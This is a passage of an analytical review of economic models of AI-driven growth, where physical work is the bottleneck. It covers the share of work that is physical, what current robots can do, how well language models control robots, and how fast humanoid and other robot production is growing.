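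Kording and Marinescu say openly that they chose the two weights in the table to make the model produce this rise and fall in wages, so it is not a forecast. If physical output has a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.2, wages rise throughout. They also rise, and then level off, if automation takes five years and the stock of AI doubles every six months during that time.

Under the model's baseline assumptions, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in intelligence jobs falls, so a falling share is a warning sign. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, a popular summary of the model, Körding and Marinescu mistakenly write that this share has to rise.

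Their evidence for saturation is suggestive at best. They note that computers and software added no more than one percentage point a year to growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, even though computing power was doubling about every two years. They also cite a US survey from late 2024, in which generative AI saved an average of 1.4% of working time across all workers. Both findings fit the theory, but slow adoption would explain them just as well, and AI in 2024 was far weaker than it is now. Neither finding comes from an economy in which AI could do every cognitive task.

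Kording and Marinescu's more important assumption is that firms cannot profitably replace physical workers with machines. They defend this by comparing how fast AI and robot prices fall. They estimate that the price of AI for a given task halves about every six months. According to figures from the investment firm ARK, which were partly a forecast, the price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving roughly every 13 years.

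One reader of the popular article objected that AI could design robots, and factories to make them, that would quickly increase its power over the physical world. Kording and Marinescu's paper partly answers this by proposing that, if robots take over some physical work, the two sectors be renamed "human domain" and "machine domain" and the equations kept. The algebra still works, but much of the conclusion is lost. If the human domain shrinks every year, the ceiling keeps rising, and the model does not determine how fast.

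### Whether valuable output needs much more physical work

In the online post *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an engineer who builds AI systems offers a different reply, accepting that physical work is slow to expand but denying that rapid growth needs much more of it. The post responds to Ege Erdil, one of the builders of GATE, who expects AI to speed up growth mainly through broad automation and capital accumulation.

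The engineer argues that people spend more on light, expensive goods as they get richer. Explosive growth might then mean more elaborate hospitals and medical equipment rather than ten houses and aeroplanes per person, which would be of little use. Making such goods may depend more on research, design and coordination than on moving large amounts of material.

An MRI scanner often costs more than a million dollars. The engineer asked OpenAI's o3 model to trace that cost back through the supply chain. Much of it came from the specialised equipment needed to make the superconducting magnet. That equipment is expensive because skilled people design and build it in small numbers. The engineer doesn't trust o3's exact figures, but the general point is reasonable. If skilled labour were free, such equipment could be much cheaper, and the capital stock could grow much faster than it ever has. For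 comparison, South Korea's capital stock grew by about 13% a year at its fastest.

The post also uses solar panels to show that physical limits allow rapid growth. A panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, so an economy powered only by solar panels could grow by up to 100% a year if its energy use per dollar of output stayed the same.

In Kording and Marinescu's model, this reply amounts to a lower weight on physical output, a higher elasticity of substitution between the two sectors, or cheaper physical capital. Any of these would raise the ceiling. The argument about expensive machines is strong because much of today's capital is expensive due to the cognitive work that goes into it.

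But the skilled labour needed for an MRI scanner includes winding magnets, machining parts and installing the finished scanner in a hospital. AI without robots would make only the design and planning free. Similarly, the solar figure covers energy but leaves out the workers and factories that produce the panels. And if people want scanners and nurses together, cheaper scanners would raise demand for nurses and make them scarcer.

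An economy can have high output without full automation. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that new kinds of products could make GDP ambiguous, while physical growth is easier to measure. An economy might double its measured output with better medicines and entertainment while building very few robots, so people would still do the manual work. Replacing them would take a very large number of physical machines, however little material the rest of the economy uses.

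### Paying for physical work in compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a conclusion opposite to Kording and Marinescu's: output can grow as fast as compute, with no ceiling. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, uses the term AGI for technology that can do all economically valuable work with compute, including physical work. The model rests on a general version of GATE's rule for digital workers:

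X = L + Q/α

For each kind of work, X is the amount done, L is the human labour devoted to it, Q is the compute devoted to it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of that labour. Restrepo assumes that every α eventually becomes finite and that total compute grows without limit.

The model separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can keep growing only if that work also grows or its value rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay at its present level while the economy grows.

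It follows that compute eventually does all the bottleneck work, possibly alongside people. If the economy left one bottleneck to a fixed number of people, the value of that work would keep rising until using compute for it became worthwhile. When every bottleneck is automated, output approaches

Y = A × (total compute + the compute that human workers save)

plus a limited contribution from supplementary work. A is a constant. Output now grows at the same rate as compute, even if technology doesn't otherwise improve. If AI also does scientific research, output grows faster than compute.

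A worker's pay in this economy can't exceed the cost of the compute that would replace them. Total wages still end up higher than they would be without AI, because a group of people could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. But wages stop rising with output, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Restrepo explicitly assumes that computers can control machines to do physical work, and where appropriate Q stands for a bundle of energy and computing resources. This is a large assumption, because most of the examples of bottlenecks are physical. If compute doubled every year, food, housing and electricity in the model would eventually double every year too.

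As evidence that Q can grow without limit, Restrepo cites Moore's law and a thousandfold rise in the world's computing power from 1980 to 2007. This evidence covers only chips, so it is of little use for judging how fast Q can grow if Q also has to include robots, tractors and power lines.

In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that his result holds only if AI can replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. They also object that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Ordinary processors got 52% faster each year from 1994 to 2003 but only 4% faster each year from 2015 to 2018. Chips for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If chips improve slowly, the world must build more chip plants and power stations to keep compute growing.

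In one respect, Thompson and colleagues require less for unlimited growth than Restrepo does. If tasks are close enough substitutes, output can grow without limit even when AI does only some of them. Physical work left to people would then not cap output.

### Bara's amendment and its 92 years

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, tries to make physical work harder to automate in Restrepo's model. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find effortless, such as walking or picking up a cup, can take far more computation than things they find difficult, such as algebra. Bara gives physical tasks a much higher α than cognitive tasks, and makes α infinite for some physical tasks.

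In Restrepo's model, the compute a task requires, α, already varies by task, although Bara presents this variation as a departure from Restrepo. Bara's real change is to add tasks with an infinite α, which no amount of compute can do. If such a task is essential, people will always do it and will keep a share of income.

Separating cognitive from physical work does not necessarily put a ceiling on output. Bara combines the two in a Cobb-Douglas function. With equal exponents, multiplying compute by 2.5 every year raises output by 58% a year with no additional manual workers. A CES function with an elasticity of substitution below 1 would eventually stop that growth.

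Bara also gives a numerical example in which physical work can be automated in the end. One hour of human cognitive work takes 10^14 FLOP to replace, and one hour of physical work takes 10^21. The workforce supplies a billion hours a year, so replacing physical work takes 10^30 FLOP a year. The world starts with 10^22 and adds about 22% annually. Cognitive work becomes automatable after 11.5 years and physical work after

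ln(10^30 / 10^22) / 0.2 = 92 years

The growth rate is much too low for AI. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If total compute grew at that rate, the 92 years would fall to 20, and cognitive work would take two and a half years.

Two other inputs are doubtful. Bara introduces 10^22 as the number of operations that the world's AI chips can do per second, then uses it as the number per year, which makes the starting stock about 30 million times too small. A billion hours is the work of only 500,000 people, while the world has roughly 3.5 billion workers. The table shows how many years pass under each correction before physical work becomes automatable.

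| Inputs | Compute grows 22% a year | Compute grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Bara's own | 92 years | 20 years |
| Starting compute corrected | 6 years | 1 year |
| Starting compute and workforce corrected | 50 years | 11 years |

A range of one to 92 years is too wide to be a useful forecast. But the example shows that when compute grows quickly, a task that needs far more compute than another becomes feasible surprisingly soon after it. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, one that needs ten million times as much becomes feasible only about 18 years later.

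None of these dates accounts for the robots that physical work would need. Bara assigns bricklaying a high compute requirement, but once the world has enough FLOP, bricklaying is automated in the model even if there are no robots to lift the bricks. The requirement is close to GATE's, since a full-time physical worker takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP a year, twice what GATE requires for its hardest task.

One way to add robots would be to write the physical work done as

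X = L + the smaller of Q/α and R

where R is the number of workers that the existing robots could replace if they had all the compute they needed. Physical work would then become fully automated at the later of two dates, one for compute and one for robots. Bara's calculation gives only the date for compute.

### When automation outruns the machines

A shortage of capital can also limit the gains from automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, every automated task needs some capital, so as automation spreads, the same stock of machines has to cover more tasks. They show that once the share of tasks machines can do passes K/(K + L), where K is the capital stock and L is labor, automating another task adds nothing to output until firms build more capital.

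In their simulations, K starts at 4.6 and L at 1, measured so that one unit of either does the same work on an automated task. The threshold is therefore 82% of tasks, and the starting share is 61%. If technology jumped past the threshold overnight, their equations imply that output would rise by only 31%, while wages would fall by 64%.

That is a much smaller gain than the 4.5-fold rise from GATE's equation with fixed capital. The results differ because the GATE calculation treats digital workers as unlimited, whereas Korinek and Suh assume that automation draws on a limited stock of machines. Their assumption describes manual work better.

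The path of wages depends on whether investment keeps pace with automation. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages collapse if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by more than 18% a year. Between 9% and 18%, wages keep growing, but a shortage of capital slows their growth. Below 9%, capital keeps up, and faster automation means faster wage growth.

One of their scenarios resembles AGI without robots. AI quickly automates a large share of tasks, such as most cognitive jobs, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse as people compete for the remaining work. Firms meanwhile keep adding capital, and around year 9 labour becomes scarce again and wages recover.

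The nine-year recovery depends on the same assumption of very productive capital as Korinek and Suh's 18% growth rate. If capital's productivity were closer to today's, the recovery would presumably take longer.

Low wages could also delay full automation, even if robots were technically ready. If millions of former office workers look for jobs in warehouses and on building sites, they could push down wages there, and robots would have to be even cheaper before anyone bought them. Neither GATE nor Bara's example includes this effect.

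### Data and capital together

Robots also need to learn, and Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model where the data might come from. In their model, doing a task produces data about it. The productivity of capital in that task is

f × D^η

where D is the stock of data, f is a constant that varies by task, and η is between 0 and 1, so each additional piece of data helps less than the one before. Data never wears out. Farboodi, Koh and Xia have in mind cases such as self-driving cars, which collect data as they drive, and AI that learns surgery from video.

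Suppose the capital stock is fixed and machines do everything. More output brings more data, which makes the machines more productive, but with diminishing returns. If η is 0.5, output rises by the same amount every year, so the growth rate falls towards zero. If instead data is fixed and capital can grow, we get the simple economy described earlier, which grows at a constant rate of s × A − d.

When data and machines can both grow, each removes the limit on the other. Data makes machines more productive, which leaves more output to invest in machines, and the additional machines produce more data. Farboodi, Koh and Xia prove that output then becomes infinite in finite time. No real economy can do that, so the useful part of the result is the acceleration before that point.

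The proof treats all tasks alike, so it has no group of physical tasks that lack data. Farboodi and colleagues say that this simplification affects the share of tasks that machines take over, but not the result for output. They also assume that machines can become more productive without limit. More data can make a robot better at laying bricks, but there is a physical limit to how fast its arm can move.

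Their results without capital growth are closer to a world with few robots. Even if the economy eventually automates nearly everything, the last tasks take a very long time to automate. In their simulations with complementary tasks, the automated share rises roughly with the logarithm of time, so it grows about as much from year 10 to year 100 as from year 1 to year 10. Sharing data between tasks increases automation but doesn't change this long-run pace.

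They also consider an economy with a "core" of tasks such as coding, which have plenty of data, and a "periphery" of tasks with little. Physical work would fit in the periphery. They warn that success in the core can delay automation in the periphery by drawing capital away, but under their formula this happens only when tasks are good substitutes. When tasks are complements, as most of the models here assume, a more productive core makes capital cheaper relative to labour, so the periphery is automated sooner.

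Markets may still put too little capital into tasks with little data. A firm that runs clumsy early robots pays the full cost, while everyone benefits from what the robots learn. Farboodi, Koh and Xia find that when tasks are complements, a planner would at first put more capital into data-poor tasks than firms do. Robot companies that keep their data private would capture more of the benefit, though others would then learn less.

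### Which assumptions create a ceiling

In all these models, output has a ceiling when physical and cognitive work are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, and some essential physical input cannot grow. Kording and Marinescu assume both conditions. Restrepo keeps physical work essential but lets compute supply it, so the ceiling disappears. Bara's version with an infinite α fixes the supply of physical work but sets the elasticity at 1, so growth continues.

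We can't tell from the equations whether either condition will hold. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that nobody has directly measured the elasticity between physical and intelligence output. They use the figure for capital and labour in manufacturing because they see capital as more like a physical input and labour as more like an intelligent one. But factory labour is partly physical, and past data come from an economy where thinking was never close to free.

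The limit on output depends heavily on the elasticity chosen. With a weight of 0.2 on physical output, unlimited AI in their model can raise Y to at most 0.2^(1/ρ) times P. That is 11 times P at their baseline elasticity of 0.6. Across the range of 0.45 to 0.87 that Erdil and Besiroglu cite for capital and labour in the United States, the limit rises from about 4 times P to about 48,000 times P. The upper figure is too high to matter for any forecast of the next few decades.

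Robots can add to the amount of physical work done. In GATE's equation, once cognitive work is unlimited, T rises in proportion to the amount of manual work, whether people or robots do it. Doubling manual work therefore doubles the ceiling, provided that other capital keeps up. If all of the world's 3.5 billion workers had moved into manual jobs, the first doubling would require enough robots to do the work of another 3.5 billion people. If nobody had moved and 40% of workers were doing manual work, the robots would need to do the work of 1.4 billion. Fewer robots would be needed if they worked day and night.

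## How much work is physical, and how much of it robots can do

If AI did unlimited desk work and people did everything else, the limit on output would depend on how much of today's work is physical. Published measurements for the United States range from about 35% to 66%, mainly because researchers count different things. If all displaced workers moved to manual jobs and capital kept up, then by GATE's equation output could rise about 14-fold at the low end of that range, but only 3-fold at the high end.

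### Counting jobs, tasks, hours and wages

O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, describes nearly 19,000 tasks, many of which combine thinking with physical work. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, give the example of diagnosing and repairing heating systems. Working out why a boiler has stopped is mostly reasoning, while replacing its pump is physical. Studies differ on how much work is physical partly because they treat such mixed tasks differently.

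*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) classifies whole occupations by whether they can be done from home. It uses O\*NET survey answers to rule out those in which, for example, most people work outdoors every day or the average worker uses email less than once a month. The remaining occupations account for 37% of US jobs and 46% of all wages. A heating technician can't work from home, so this method counts the entire job as in-person, including the reasoning it involves.

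A newsletter issue from Epoch AI looked at tasks instead. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label every task in O\*NET, and a small sample was checked by hand. GPT-4o labelled about 34% of tasks as remote. Only 13% of occupations had all of their top five tasks labelled remote, far fewer than Dingel and Neiman's result would suggest. The newsletter's explanation is that Dingel and Neiman were asking what people could do from home in a pandemic, when patients accepted a video call in place of an examination. According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, Dingel and Neiman regard 37% as an upper bound.

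Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga split tasks into smaller activities, so the technician's diagnosis and repair get separate ratings. Three language models rated 23,850 combinations of task and activity. Where their ratings differed, the models rated again with each other's reasoning as input. Weighted by employment and time spent, 49% of US working hours are purely digital. Another 15% involve sensing or moving around without handling anything. Handling objects accounts for 16% in predictable settings, such as a fixed workstation, and just under 20% in unpredictable ones, such as the boiler cupboard. Less than 1% is work so dynamic that a five-second pause would ruin it. The last three categories add up to 36%, although the paper's text gives 31.6%.

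The McKinsey Global Institute's figure for physical work is almost the same. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 35% of US work hours and finds that it takes up more than half the working day for about 40% of workers.

| What counts as physical or in-person | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that people can't do remotely | Tasks | 66% |
| Jobs that people can't do entirely from home | Jobs | 63% |
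| The same jobs, weighted by pay | Wages | 54% |
| Sensing, moving or handling things | Hours | 51% |
| Handling things only | Hours | 36% |
| Work that needs physical capabilities | Hours | 35% |

Much of the gap between the top and bottom rows is work that people do in person but that needs little dexterity, such as teaching. The wage figure is the most relevant one for a growth model because it measures what the work is worth today. Hours are better for estimating how many robots full automation would need, and the most useful number for that is the 36% for handling.

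That number is less certain than its decimals suggest. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga classify the heating technician's diagnosis as purely digital but a chiropractor's as handling in an unpredictable setting, even though the technician also has to get to the boiler, remove its cover and take measurements. One of the two researchers fixed household plumbing by sending photographs to Anthropic's Claude, but a person still had to take the photographs and do the repair by hand. The models were also asked what it would take for AI to halve the time a task needs, which is much easier than doing the task without people.

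All these figures are for the United States. Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to 85 other countries and found that a smaller share of jobs could be done from home in poorer ones. GATE models the automation of work worldwide, where the physical share is therefore probably higher than in the United States.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, which Bara tried to build into Restrepo's model, is that machines do poorly at things people find effortless. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation in a 1988 book. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to make people good at it.

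Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications* that how long ago a skill evolved can't fully explain how hard it is for machines. Basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil argues that the skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes, far too little to store the brain's 100 trillion connections. Evolution could instead improve how the brain learns, along with the eyes and hands it learns with.

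Erdil's practical rule is that AI should master skills few people have, such as research in mathematics, before skills nearly everyone has, such as picking up a cup. Where evolution has pushed everyone close to the limit of a skill, people differ little in it and think of it as easy. Erdil expects the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate than that of programmers or novelists.

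Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scores 19,000 O\*NET tasks on how much people differ in ability, how much training data exists, how much tacit knowledge the task takes and how far the brain's algorithms are ahead of AI's. Maintenance, farming and construction are the least exposed to automation by this measure. Maintenance and construction workers repair and build physical capital, so an expanding economy would need them most. The scores agree fairly well with an earlier index (a correlation of 0.72), but both rest on judgements about what should be easy for AI, so their agreement doesn't test the theory behind the scores.

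Nobody has properly tested Moravec's paradox, the claim that tasks easy for people are hard for computers and vice versa, according to AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Plenty of tasks are easy for both, such as playing noughts and crosses, and plenty are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers ignore these and discuss the rest, which makes the paradox look like a law. The essay also warns against taking comfort from the paradox, because computer vision was a standard example of something computers couldn't do until deep learning transformed it around 2012.

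Expert opinion can become outdated just as quickly. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, the OECD asked 12 computer scientists which parts of 13 occupational tasks AI could do. The OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* reports that the experts rated dexterous work, such as placing rods in a client's hair, among the hardest, but also saw writing concisely for a particular reader as a moderate challenge.

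### Why physical work is hard for machines now

Evolution explains why people are good at physical work. It doesn't identify what robots lack, and there are several candidates.

Bara's model and GATE treat computing power as the obstacle, since both assume that harder tasks need more of it. The evidence for this is weak. Erdil estimates that the whole brain performs 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second, which is roughly what one H100 chip can do. In a dataset compiled by Epoch AI, the largest models for robotic manipulation used about 1% as much training compute as leading models in other fields, so companies could buy more if compute were the main obstacle.

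A shortage of training data may be holding robots back. Sartor and Thompson (2024) reviewed 327 papers and found that robot models improve with more data, larger models and more compute, much as language models do. But language models had the internet to learn from. Eventual's *The limiting factor in physical AI isn't compute or architecture* quotes Kanishka Rao, director of robotics at Google DeepMind, calling data on physical interaction the core of the problem. Eventual sells data software, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, but the compute figures are consistent with it. Video only partly makes up for the shortage. As Li notes in a blog post, a video of a hand closing on a mug doesn't record how hard the fingers press, and generated video is least accurate about contact, the hardest part of handling objects.

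Hardware seems to limit robots less than one might expect. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch. Current robot hands are better than these hooks. But an amputee also has a shoulder, a sense of balance and another arm, and can work all day. Yee and colleagues report that most humanoid robots run for only two to four hours on a charge, and list dexterity and safety around people as unsolved problems.

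The remaining candidate is reliability. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time, so long jobs are much harder for robots than short ones. People make mistakes too, but they notice and correct most of them. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a set of household challenges published in January 2026, in which the "long horizon" tasks were taking out the rubbish and frying an egg, each of which takes a person five minutes at most.

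### What robots can do

Factories have used robots for decades, but most of those robots repeat fixed movements. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) covers only robots that perceive and decide for themselves. Many of these now run on general-purpose control models. Developers train these models on broad data, such as images, text, simulations or recordings of robots, and then adjust them for a particular task. The best-known type is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

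Rivière and Denain found robots in regular commercial use for tasks that mainly involve moving around, such as delivering food and inspecting infrastructure, and for simple picking in warehouses. Most other handling of objects by robots was still limited to laboratories in February 2026. The table gives the main results they collected.

| Task | Setting | Success rate | Speed against a person |
|---|---|---|---|
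| Picking and stowing varied items (Amazon's Vulcan) | Working warehouse | Over 99% | About equal |
| Unloading boxes (Boston Dynamics' Stretch) | Working warehouse | Over 99% | Apparently faster |
| Plugging connectors into battery packs (CATL) | Factory | 99% | About equal |
| Sorting packages (Figure) | One-hour demonstration | About 95% | 4 times slower |
| Lacing a shoe (ByteDance) | Laboratory | 83% | 5 times slower |
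| Using a key and other fine tasks (Physical Intelligence) | Demonstrations | 52% on average | 5 times slower with the key |

The warehouse success rates come from interviews with roboticists, and CATL's figures are the company's own. The two warehouse robots also do easier work than their success rates suggest. Vulcan is a fixed arm in an area closed to people, and it requests help when it can't handle an item. An employee has to bring Stretch to the right place.

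Slowness is less of a problem than unreliability, because robots can work longer hours. A robot that works at a third of human speed for 20 hours a day does nearly seven hours of human work, so replacing one full-time worker takes slightly more than one robot. It takes four robots if they work at a tenth of human speed.

Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without more training. Physical Intelligence has shown its robots doing laundry and tidying in homes that were new to them, but for most other tasks, developers showed robots working only with the objects they had practised on. A robot that can use a key, for example, may work only with that key and lock.

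Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives robots' success rate as 89% on simulated manipulation and only 12% on what it calls real household tasks. The 12% figure is widely quoted, but eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* identifies the household test as BEHAVIOR-1K, which is also a simulation. The comparison shows that long, varied chores are much harder for robots than short, tidy ones, but it doesn't measure how robots perform in people's homes.

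Sustained work is the better test, and by 2026 robots were doing some outside warehouses. According to IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing*, AGIBOT's G2 ran for 140 hours without stopping on an electronics production line, with a 99.9% success rate. Agility Robotics' Digit, which moves bearing parts in a South Carolina factory, has worked more than 65,000 hours across all its customers, about as many as 31 full-time employees work in a year. This is productive work, but the amount is very small, and it is mostly moving similar objects between known places.

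Companies seldom publish how long their robots work between interventions, which would be more informative than a success rate. If a robot handles an item every ten seconds, a 99% success rate means a failure about every 17 minutes, and a 99.9% rate means one about every 2.8 hours. A supervisor could look after several robots at 99% and dozens at 99.9%, but neither rate would be good enough for a robot working alone on a roof.

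Automation has gone furthest in driving. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga say Waymo's driverless taxis give more than 450,000 paid rides a week in over 15 cities. Driving is physical work in an unpredictable setting, though a car doesn't have to handle objects.

Yee and colleagues estimate that existing technology could automate physical tasks that take up 13% of US working hours, or somewhat over a third of all physical work. Their estimate includes technology shown only in a laboratory, and they count any machine that does physical work as a robot. Robots do few handling tasks commercially, so the share that a firm could buy a machine for today must be much smaller.

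Forecasts of robots' progress differ widely. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga expect machines to be able to do handling work within 3 to 5 years in predictable settings and within 7 to 15 years in unpredictable ones. They expect some valuable tasks sooner and give no date for the most dynamic work. In *The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki thought that robots could reach human speed and 90% reliability across general manipulation by the end of 2026, but conceded that they had reached neither when the essay appeared. None of the results above comes close to showing that robots have done so since.

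### Would AGI quickly solve robot control?

Binder thinks AGI would be able to operate robots, almost by definition, because it can do every job a person can do through a computer, and a person can operate a robot that way. AGI would also need spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control to do all remote work, since engineers and animators use these skills. Any remaining problems would be engineering problems, which AGI could work on itself. For example, it might design simpler tools that bolt directly onto a robot arm, so the robot doesn't have to grip a handle made for fingers.

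This argument depends on how AGI is defined. Hardly anyone operates robots remotely for a living, so a panel that judges AI on today's desk jobs could declare that AGI had arrived while AI was still clumsy at controlling a robot hand. The panel forecasts described earlier use such a definition. Davidson's definition, which includes deciding how to move, comes much closer to guaranteeing what Binder expects.

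In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested how well general language models control simulated robots and a real four-legged one. When the models had to direct each movement of a simulated arm, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. When they directed a humanoid's joints themselves or wrote its control program, no model got it to stand up from the floor.

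The models did far better when they supervised a separate control model already trained to move. Even then, the pair usually performed worse than the control model alone, though the best supervisors closed most of the gap and helped with tasks the control model couldn't do by itself.

Speed is another obstacle. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the language models worked out each movement. Keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 decisions a second, and the models managed less than one every two seconds. An intelligent model could overcome this limit by writing or training a fast controller, and several produced controllers that kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds.

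The trend supports Binder more than current performance does. On Berman and colleagues' combined score, Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.39, against 0.12 for Claude Opus 4, which came out about a year earlier. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that an Anthropic model completed a set of robot tasks on its own 20 times faster than an earlier human record. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, connects this to the "bitter lesson", the view that general methods with more computing power eventually beat specialised ones. However, a speed record doesn't measure dexterity, and the arm tests show how much dexterity is still missing.

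The opposing view is that robots need experience of the physical world, which takes time to collect however intelligent the model is. Michael observes that progress in robotics is only weakly tied to progress in leading AI models. Robot developers use small language and vision models to understand instructions and recognise objects. These models are already good enough, so a better one doesn't improve the robot's movements. But Michael thinks leading models could overtake the specialised ones.

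Waymo's history suggests that trials can be slow. The company began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago and has only recently begun carrying large numbers of passengers. But its engineers had far weaker AI for most of that time, so the delay is a poor guide to how long AGI would need.

Some of the delay comes from the time it takes to show that a robot is reliable, even if it is already skilled enough. To be 95% confident that a robot causes a serious accident less than once in 10 million hours, a company needs about 30 million hours of operation without a serious accident. A fleet of 100 robots working 20 hours a day would take 41 years to reach that total, and a fleet of 10,000 would take five months. The company might have to start again after a major software change. Ordinary mistakes are much quicker to measure. Showing that a robot needs help less than once in 1,000 hours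 takes about 3,000 hours without human help, which the smaller fleet could complete in two days.

Trials would therefore delay robots most while there are still few of them, and in jobs where they could kill someone, such as surgery or lifting beams above a crew. In a factory without people, AGI could learn from its failures quickly and cheaply. Binder's argument is strongest for these factories, which could also make more robots. The argument is weaker for homes, hospitals and crowded building sites, which full automation also has to include.

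Researchers could test which side is closer to the truth by having skilled people remotely operate the same robots on tasks that AI fails. If the operators succeed at a task, the hardware is good enough and the problem is control. If they also fail, the task requires better hands or sensors, which better AI could perhaps design.

Another test is to keep the robot data fixed and swap in each new general model. If robots get better at handling unfamiliar objects with each new model, intelligence is substituting for experience, and AGI would probably bring capable robots soon. If they improve only when developers add thousands of hours of robot data, progress will depend on how fast developers can collect it.

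Deployment records would also help if companies published interventions per hour for each new site. They would show whether a robot starts work in its fiftieth factory as reliably as it finished in the forty-ninth, which would mean it had learned something general, or needs weeks of correction every time. In the second case, the robot would still depend on local trials, and the total time for those trials would grow with the variety of workplaces.

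## How fast robot production has grown and could grow

Even skilled robots could replace manual workers only as fast as companies could build them. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Denain and Rivière assume that capable robots exist and ask how fast ordinary industry, with human engineers, managers and factory workers, could produce them. They estimate that if demand soared at the end of 2027, the world could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. But more than a billion people do manual work, so replacing them all would take years of further growth in production.

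### How many robots the world makes now

Denain and Rivière give these estimates:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual production, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

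The last column describes annual production, and the number of robots at work can grow at a different rate. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, publishes both figures for factory robots, most of which are arms. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, companies installed just over 600,000 factory robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before. The number in operation rose by 9% to 5 million. At that rate, it would double in about eight years.

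The eight-year doubling time for the production of robot arms is uncertain because growth varies with the period measured. IFR's *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) gives 552,946 installations in 2022 and 542,076 in 2024. Installations then rose 11% in 2025, a rate that would double them in less than seven years, but growth from 2022 to 2025 averaged less than 3% a year, a doubling time of about 25 years. IFR's forecast of 806,000 installations in 2029 implies a doubling time of about nine years. Arms are a slow-growing product on any of these figures, although Denain and Rivière note that their growth picked up once before, when Chinese manufacturing expanded in the 2010s.

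Four-legged robots are the best evidence of how fast production of a new and useful robot can grow. Customers buy them to inspect and guard sites, and Chinese makers have cut prices to as little as $1,600, less than a tenth of what the American company Boston Dynamics charges.

Humanoids have the fastest growth but the least reliable figures. Denain and Rivière's figure of 16,000 matches Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. TechNode (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia counted about 13,000, while another firm, IDC (2026), counted more than 18,000. IFR's first count of humanoids was only about 7,000. It leaves out consumer and military models, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), and includes only full-size machines, taller than 140 cm, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional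 Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

Shipments kept growing quickly in 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, almost four times as many as a year earlier. IDC's figure for the same months, reported by Koetsier (2026) in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, is nearly 25,000. A Chinese industry report covered by Tao and Zhang (2026) in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* puts shipments from China alone at more than 40,000, so it presumably uses a much looser definition.

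DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports the newest figures, from Counterpoint, which counted over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, as many as in the whole of 2025, and over 38,000 in the first nine months. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000, which implies that annual production is doubling in just under seven months. TrendForce's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) predicted in April that Chinese output would at most roughly double over the year, but it had already done so by September.

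Projecting this growth far ahead would still be a mistake. If production doubled every six months until 2035, companies would make 17 billion humanoids that year, about two for every person on Earth. The trend also covers only a few years. Counterpoint's Charles Moon told Daily Maverick that companies mostly made prototypes in 2024, so the first years of data provide little evidence about mass production.

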